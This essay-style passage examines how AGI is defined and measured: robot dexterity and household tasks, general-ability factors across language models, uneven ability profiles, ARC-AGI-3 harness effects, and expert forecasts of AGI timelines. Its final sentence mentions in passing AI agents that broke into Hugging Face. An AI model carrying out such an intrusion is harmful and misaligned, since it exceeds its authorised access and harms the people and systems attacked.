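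No such test is generally accepted. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point in response to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said after the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived.

### Moravec's paradox and its causes

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier for computers to match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The contrast has since grown. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems. That December, DeGeurin (2026) wrote in *Robots are finally folding towels* that folding a single towel was among the trickiest tasks robots had yet attempted.

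Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these skills until people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it seems difficult mainly because people are not very good at it.

This account fits mathematics but not the differences between physical skills. Navigation is far older than tool use, yet robots navigate much better than they use tools. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots were already delivering food and inspecting underwater pipelines commercially, while most robotic handling and assembly remained in the laboratory.

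Rivière and Denain explain this by the damage small errors can do. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Errors also make practice harder, because a robot arm may damage itself or the kitchen, whereas a language model can make billions of wrong guesses in training without breaking anything. However, mistakes in a simulator do no damage, and robot-control systems still fail at many simulated tasks, so damage cannot be the whole explanation.

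The other proposed cause is a shortage of recorded movement. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 8,000 years to read the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. By contrast, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, supplies about 1,950 hours (81 days) of demonstrations, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). People had to record these demonstrations by steering a robot through each chore.

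Two companies have tested how much such data matters. The American company Figure trained two versions of its humanoid robot's control system on the same examples of three chores. One had first learned from Figure's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that, with everything else kept the same, the success rate in unfamiliar homes was 56% with the videos and 9% without them.

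Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops general-purpose models for controlling robots, tested versions of its model π0.5 trained without parts of the data. The company reports that with all the data, the robot followed 94% of instructions in situations unlike its training. Without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, it followed 33%.

Scarce data therefore has the best experimental support as an explanation for why robots fail in new surroundings, though both companies were testing their own products. Narrow margins for error better explain why robots are worse at handling objects than at moving around. The evolutionary age of physical skills may explain why people underestimate them, but it does not identify what robots lack.

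Robots may also need a different kind of data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that videos of people at work would not teach robots to use their hands, because dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record. Figure's result suggests that such videos can help, but its robot was picking up toys, folding towels and making beds, tasks that require less delicate touch than fitting a key into a lock.

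### Household robots in 2026

Some robots can make coffee. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports Physical Intelligence's claim that its model π0.7 makes espresso as well as an earlier version trained specifically for the task. That comparison is between two of the company's own models and does not show how well either would do in a stranger's kitchen. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes a demonstration in which Memo, a wheeled robot, filled the filter, pressed down the grounds and served an espresso.

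The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot put six robots to work in a convenience store, where they made 147 coffees. According to Chip.pl's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026), AgiBot counted 1,730 completed tasks, but 683 of these were greeting or serving customers, and two of the robots failed the company's own exam. The organisers made the work harder by moving products and blocking the aisles. Even so, each robot had an assigned job in one shop, whereas the coffee test requires a robot to cope with a house it has never seen.

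Even a good model can fail at using an unfamiliar appliance. Without help, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 failed to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. It succeeded only when a person coached it through each step. It is also hard to tell how new the task was. The company found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in its own training data, but The Decoder pointed out that a public dataset also used in training showed a robot arm opening one and putting a bottle inside.

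Figure's trial is the closest large measurement to the coffee test. In 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, working with furniture and objects it had not seen before. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore within a time limit and no human had to intervene for safety. In *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, Леви reports 237 successes in 420 attempts. If success on one chore did not affect the next, a robot with that record would complete three in a row 18% of the time. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

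General language models have recently begun to compete with purpose-built robot controllers. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra choose each movement of two simulated robot arms from camera images, without training it for the task. It succeeded in 22% of 2,100 trials, a higher average than any of 40 publicly listed robot models. The comparison was not quite equal because Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring.

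Astra did best when a task depended on understanding, such as arranging digits to make the largest number (60%, compared with 5% for the best robot model). On tasks that required precision, Astra averaged 4% and the best robot model about 20%. Astra poured liquid into a cup in 4% of attempts, and the best robot model did so in 42%. One would expect this pattern if text and pictures teach a model what to do but not how to move.

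The next table sets these measurements beside an easier one from Rivière and Denain's review and a benchmark of common sense, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026).

| Task | How unfamiliar | Success rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | Uniform items, one repeated job | 99.4% | DYNA Robotics, the maker |
| Three household chores | New homes and objects | 56% | Figure, the maker |
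| 42 simulated tasks | No robot training for the test | 22% (GPT-6 Astra) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Handling objects with common sense | No training on the test tasks | At most 30% on any task | *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* |

The tasks differ too much for the percentages to isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, but high reliability appears only where the work hardly varies. In the common-sense benchmark, the robot models' success rate fell to zero when the object was inside a container, which matters for making coffee because most people keep their coffee in a tin or a cupboard. Models with different designs failed in similar ways, and the researchers suspect that the models' shared data is the cause.

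Searching a room may be easier for a system that combines a language model with ready-made skills. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) connected Astra to a humanoid robot that remembers where it has seen things. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot collected bags of coffee, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. These demonstrations show that the system can do such errands, but not how often it fails.

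Robotics products on sale still depend on human help. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that owners of 1X's $20,000 home robot NEO can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. Customers of Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a service launched in October, upload data and adapt a model to their own application, which the coffee test would not allow.

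When Rivière and Denain published their review in February, robots seemed further from assembling the model Ferrari than from making coffee. The closest example of assembly they found was a robot that positioned planks for a simple IKEA shelf while a person put in all the screws.

### Does it matter that talk came first?

AI could have enormous effects before any robot passes these tests. Mathematics, software and much of AI research require no physical work except maintaining the computers. An AI that designs experiments can also ask people to carry them out, so billions of people are available to do physical work for it from the start.

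Better thinking could then improve robots. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in less than 1% of trials, compared with 22% for Astra on the same tasks. General progress in language models thus carried over to physical tasks, at least in simulation. Better control software can also make a large difference on some tasks without new machinery. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), a round of improvements to robot programs raised success at fastening screws from 9% to 82%, but success at making toast stayed at 29%.

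People who expect physical work to be the bottleneck point out that speeding up one stage of a project leaves the others as slow as before. Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop, six for analysis and design and four for building and testing prototypes. If AI made the analysis and design instantaneous, the project would still take four years, only 2.5 times as fast. AI could shorten those four years by choosing better experiments. If half the tests became unnecessary, the battery would be ready in two years, but the remaining cells would still need time to age.

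The importance of dexterity also varies by industry. Rivière and Denain describe one view that factories have already divided their work between specialized machines and human thinking, so better robot hands would transform few tasks. The opposing view is that cheaper, more adaptable robots would let small firms automate work that could never justify a custom assembly line. In construction, a shortage of workers already limits building, and constantly changing sites are difficult for robots. The shortage would quickly hold back any effort to build far more laboratories and power stations.

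Brooks doubts that a single advance will remove such obstacles. In 2018 he compared AI with early aviation, where the Wright brothers succeeded by solving control, and guessed that AI lacked at least a hundred discoveries of that kind. His 2025 essay adds that a full-sized walking robot can badly injure someone if it falls, a problem that better software may not solve. Since 2018, language models have gained abilities that he then treated as distant, such as discussing a complicated plan with a client, so his guess may have been too high. The robots that Figure tested are still far from able to provide the physical care he described.

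Even after a capable robot existed, factories would have to build it in large numbers. Market Business News cites industry figures of more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, up 11% in a year. Starting at that rate, factories would need about 28 years to build 100 million robots if output kept growing by 11% annually, but less than eight if it doubled every year. AI that only talks could help achieve the faster rate by designing the robots and planning the factories, but people and existing machines would have to build the first ones.

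## Why the measures disagree: uneven ability profiles

By 2025 a language model could pass for a person in a short chat, but the best AI agent completed only one in forty freelance projects. A year later, robots still had trouble handling towels. People who expected the signs of human-level AI to appear together were generalizing from humans, who tend to have these abilities together.

### Why one ability predicts another in people

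In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists disagree about whether g is a real capacity of the mind or only a summary of the correlations between test scores, but it helps with prediction either way.

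Suppose scores for writing and planning have a correlation of 0.5. Someone two standard deviations above the mean in writing will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean in planning, and has an 88% chance of being a better planner than most people. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%. An employer can therefore learn something about how an applicant would run a project from a well-written letter alone.

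The same inference can fail for machines even if their abilities are perfectly correlated, as these invented scores show:

| | Conversation | Running a project |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| A typical articulate person | 90 | 80 |

Among the three models, conversation scores predict the order of the project scores exactly. But an employer who talked to Model C and assumed the human pattern would expect a project score of about 80, when the actual score is 30. A correlation describes how the models compare with each other but doesn't measure how far each ability is from the human level.

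### One strong factor in the benchmarks

Several researchers have looked for a general factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Most have found one, and it is often stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, estimated that a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) estimated 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) estimated almost 70%, with up to two further factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though the average correlation between tasks was still 0.56.

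Krakauer found the strongest factor of all, which explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of this is an effect of time, because newer models tend to do better than older ones at everything. After he removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77%. Models also share much of their training text, and developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks, so a common factor need not come from a common ability. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac thought their own results were better described as general achievement, like that of a well-taught pupil, than as general intelligence.

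Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The second figure comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that it proves little. He also finds that the five benchmarks are negatively correlated, by −0.24 on average, once he subtracts the general factor, and he takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

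These studies therefore don't support the claim that abilities are less correlated in language models than in people. On the tests they cover, the correlation is if anything higher. But Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of easily marked written problems in mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. A strong factor among such tests cannot show that a model will keep a shop's accounts in order for a year or find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The method also misses any ability on which every model scores zero, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything.

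### Consultants on a jagged frontier

People usually call AI's uneven abilities "jagged". The word comes from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants and described the limit of its abilities as a "jagged technological frontier". Of two tasks that seem equally hard to a person, AI may be able to do only one.

The participants were 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of its consulting staff. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts. In one set of tasks, they came up with ideas for a new product and planned how to bring it to market. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, by a member of the research team, reports that consultants using AI finished 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher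 quality.

The other task was a business case that required combining figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. AI made the consultants do worse on it. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. The researchers had designed the case to defeat GPT-4, so the result shows that such tasks existed, not how common they were. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case. The more durable finding is that skilled professionals, working in their own field, did not reliably notice when a task was beyond the model's abilities. They trusted the model more than its work on other tasks justified, as the employer in the example trusted Model C.

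Differences in training explain much of the order in which AI systems gained their abilities. The web contains a great deal of conversation and factual writing, and developers can automatically reward a model for a correct sum or a program that runs. There are few records of how people work through a months-long project that goes wrong, and very little recorded movement for robots to learn from. Children, by contrast, learn to walk, talk, remember and plan over the same years, so a person who can write a report has already learnt many other skills.

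### Ten abilities, one of them missing

Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score shows this unevenness because it grades ten abilities separately before adding up the grades. The table gives the two models' scores on each ability, where 100% is the level of a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
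| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep new information after a session ends. The tests include recalling what a user discussed with a colleague yesterday, or applying a balance-sheet format that the team agreed on earlier in the week. Neither model could do this to any useful extent. Users work around this by giving the model long documents to reread each time, or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", expect them to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks, and warn that they can make a system look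 more general than it is.

The profile helps explain why a chat and a job give such different results. A five-minute conversation between strangers draws mostly on reading, writing and general knowledge, and doesn't require remembering anything from previous days. A new employee, however, needs memory storage from the second day onwards. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes working out what other people believe, yet interrogators in the two-party test still judged it human 54% of the time.

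An average conceals this kind of gap. A system that scores 90% on all ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100% on nine and 0% on the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term storage, which they say would suffer from a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects more strongly to equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent.

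The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. By this measure, the first system above still scores 90%, but the second system and GPT-5 both score 0%. If GPT-5's memory storage score improved from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise by three points, to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise to 54%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed scoring AI systems in a similar way, arguing that strength in one faculty cannot make up for the absence of another. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. The zero score would have made the mean zero, so he replaced it with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on that number. With the published scores, using 0.0001% gives a mean of about 15%, and using 1% gives about 39%. Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range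 of stricter and more lenient means and gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He notes that these are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning benchmarks, but two models are too few to tell whether that is a coincidence.

The geometric mean can also give absurd results. A deaf mathematician who scored zero on auditory processing would get a general intelligence score of zero, however well she did on the other nine abilities. Whether a gap disqualifies a system depends on what the system is supposed to do. One that can't hear might be unable to assist a composer, and one without memory can't do an office worker's job.

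Like the formula, the list of abilities is open to dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the Hendrycks definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, based on earlier psychology, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient one after seeing a model's results. The weights, however, were a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out six of the sixteen broad abilities in the human taxonomy, all physical or sensory, such as touch and coordination. If all sixteen counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on those six, its total would be 36% instead of 57%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the senses and movement half the total weight, so a system that thought perfectly but had no body could not score more than 50%.

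### How quickly ARC-AGI-3 fell

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in October 2025, and such a profile can go out of date within months. They gave GPT-5 no marks for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests a similar ability. It consists of simple games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the aim is and how to reach it.

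People can solve all the games. A score depends on whether the player finishes and how many moves they need compared with people. The foundation's paper reports that the best model when the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because it credited the same model with solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

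OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the model's low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also discarded the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

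In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the next model with both the standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The adapter uses OpenAI's methods for preserving reasoning and condensing long records. OpenAI also lets users set how much the model reasons before it acts.

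| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, the best score had risen from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. Most of that gain must have come from progress in the models. The adapter added another 37 points to Astra's score on the same day. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored higher than it did on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different software. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

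The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapter result is more useful for judging what an AI system can do to a labour market, because companies deploy models with the best software they have. The gap between the columns also shows that much of what looked like poor reasoning was poor memory, which a few engineering decisions could fix. However, the fix lasts for only one game and does not give the model the kind of storage that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which retains what the model learns for days.

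With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines. Even so, ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small, have fixed rules and end at a definite goal, unlike most situations outside a benchmark. Astra succeeded in only 22% of trials when it had to steer simulated robot arms.

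### The argument that AGI is already here

The four San Diego scholars, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, would object to a list of gaps because they think critics hold machines to a standard that no person meets. No individual has mastered every field, and people are also prone to false memories and biases, which they often assert confidently. Johnson quotes Chen's conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

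They judge machines the way we judge one another. We cannot look inside other people's heads, so we infer intelligence from what people say and do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." Passing Turing's test is part of that evidence, and results at the level of olympiad medallists and doctoral students add much more. They think we credit most people with general intelligence on far weaker evidence.

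They answer the standard objections in the same way. Lacking a body should not count against a machine, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. A model that acts only when asked can still be intelligent, as the Oracle of Delphi would be if its answers were good. Language models need far more examples than children do, but slow learning does not lessen the resulting ability, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. They also argue that commercial demands such as perfect reliability concern profit, not intelligence.

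A language model's ability profile is uneven only when compared with a human baseline. People would have enormous gaps if they were measured by what language models do easily, such as reading a long book in seconds or answering in dozens of languages. It would be odd to conclude from those gaps that people lack general intelligence.

Some of the replies concern how the models work internally. Vannacci's (2026) letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, argues that humans and language models are not two comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models to predict text, and he thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without invoking intelligence. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that the mechanism cannot explain. This standard is too strict, because by the same reasoning a complete theory of the brain would show that people are not intelligent either.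 According to Johnson, Bergen also denies that anyone has the explanation yet, saying that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the stronger point that behaviour alone cannot show that a system is intelligent, because an enormous table of prepared replies could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we judge a person by their answers, much of the inference rests on knowing that a normal human brain produced them. He compares this to buying fruit, where a glance is enough in a grocer's shop unless we know that people have been making convincing imitations. His argument closely fits the statistics of human ability. A few good answers tell us a lot about a person because we know how abilities go together in people, and we cannot assume that they go together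 the same way in a system with a different history.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues give an example of such a difference. In one study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. A test that compared only the verdicts would not have shown this difference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that current systems fail on unfamiliar problems. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken that claim, because the games were new to the model and came without instructions. The large effect of the adapter gives some support to their argument that such systems depend on people to set up their tasks.

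Other commenters at Daily Nous questioned the definition of AGI. Daniel Story points out that the scholars first define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, their definition already includes it. Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals, and finds the comparison with the oracle too brief to answer this concern.

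Chen and his colleagues are right that a few gaps do not rule out general intelligence, but an inability to retain new learning is a different kind of gap. A person who knows no chemistry can learn it by studying, whereas GPT-5 could not retain what it learnt in one conversation for the next, so experience did not fill its other gaps. Even this may not rule out intelligence. People with severe amnesia can reason well and hold a lively conversation, and few of us would call them unintelligent, though they would find it very hard to keep most jobs.

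## How the choice of milestone changes the forecast

AI abilities are uneven, so a forecast of human-level AI depends on which ability the forecaster has in mind. Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 have found that even two descriptions of what seems to be the same achievement can produce forecasts decades apart.

### Every task or every occupation

Some participants in these surveys forecast "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Participants had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

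Others forecast "full automation of labour", which applies nearly the same standard to jobs. Machines reach this milestone when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

The table gives the year by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined forecast. The 2016 row converts forecasts of about 45 and 122 years into dates.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
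|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2061 | 2138 | about 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, calls the gap surprising. One possible cause is that the 774 people who forecast full automation had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of obstacles that they would not think of when asked about "every task".

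The wording of the question changed the forecast more than a year of news did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast for when machines could do every task moved 12 years earlier, to 2047. In the 2023 survey, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the date 69 years later, to 2116. People who quote only 2047 as the experts' forecast leave out the later date given by the same profession.

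Researchers expected narrower milestones much sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 they expected AI to reach 20 of 32 specific milestones within ten years. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

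A newer survey avoids some of this vagueness with a longer definition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. For its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

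- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

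The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% dates, or around 2057.

The panel is also forecasting its own future vote, which is easy to misread. A forecaster who expects 20% of panellists to say that progress has been rapid does not necessarily think rapid progress has a 20% chance. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after critics pointed out an error of this kind.

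Forecasts also differ for reasons other than wording. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. People who choose to take part in a survey may also differ from the field as a whole. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters who volunteered for its 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That date is twenty years earlier than LEAP's, even though the definition is at least as demanding in most respects.

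### The automated coder

AI Futures Project also forecasts a much narrower milestone, the "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They make a separate forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

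They moved the dates largely because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. He estimated that the horizon doubles every four months, so that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so AI Futures added two other methods in its next update. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, the remaining time in months is

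d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months, which gives about 21 months, or roughly mid-2028. The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure:

| Today's uplift | Basis | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic employees' own estimates | 13 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
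| 1.04 | Bottom of the range in a METR experiment | 44 |

METR thought its experiment understated the benefit of AI because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Employees probably overstate the benefit.

The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures found mildly reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

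The update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecasts for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. AI Futures clarified that its dates assume progress is as fast as technically feasible. If governments halted large training runs for two years, the delay would not count against these forecasts.

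### AGI without a definition

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". The blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich grades his predictions every year and requires all the conditions of a prediction to be met, but gives no definition of AGI. The prediction cannot be graded because it has no conditions.

The definitions of AGI in use would give opposite answers about whether it has been achieved. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said it already had been. He was referring to an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 requires far more. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains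 that the system must surpass the most capable humans at a wide range of tasks and work alone for days or weeks. The developer must also be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Growth, energy, revenue and adoption

Forecasters can avoid arguing about what AI can do by predicting its effects on the economy. A common threshold for transformative AI is growth in world output of 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is close to the rate of recent decades. People would notice that difference without the panel of judges used in conversation tests.

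Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on the long Turing test, has also proposed world energy use as a milestone. Energy is a physical quantity, so statisticians do not have to decide how to value new services. But AI could become very capable before it changed the world total much. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. A thousand data centres drawing one gigawatt each would add about 5%, not counting losses in power stations.

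Company revenue responds sooner. AI Futures reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The volunteers in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue, so an accurate benchmark forecast is not enough to predict revenue. Revenue also depends on price. If competition cuts the price of an AI service by 90% and customers use five times as much, revenue halves even though AI is doing more work.

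People who bet on the AI industry like to use revenue because companies have to report it. Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) gave this as a reason for using the revenue of three prominent companies in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Marcus put his chance of losing at only about 4%, mostly from the risk that fraud or internal turmoil would ruin one of the companies. A single company's accounts can therefore mislead forecasters about the whole field.

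The number of firms or customers using AI is another possible measure, but it partly reflects how well a product fits people's habits. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that an OpenAI checkout service piloted with Walmart had disappointing results, while about half of the users of Walmart's own app had tried its built-in chatbot. Their orders were 35% larger on average, though people who planned to spend more may have been more likely to use the chatbot. Counting adopters also gives the same weight to a firm that drafts a few emails with AI and a firm that runs its accounts department with it.

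Employment data are also hard to interpret. Danish data show falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but no strong link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted AI.

All these measures lag behind capability because capability alone does not produce an economic effect. An AI system that could do an accountant's job at five times an accountant's wage could help satisfy LEAP's definition of AGI, but few firms would buy it. Even if it were cheaper, licensing rules and slow reorganisation could delay its effects by years. Observer estimates that even the AI already in use would take more than a decade to have its full effect on institutions and labour markets.

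deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when people can show him its effects now. Economic measures are well suited to settling an argument with a sceptic like him. They are much less useful to a government that wants to prepare, and they can miss dangers altogether. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no need of customers, and their attack would not show up in growth figures.

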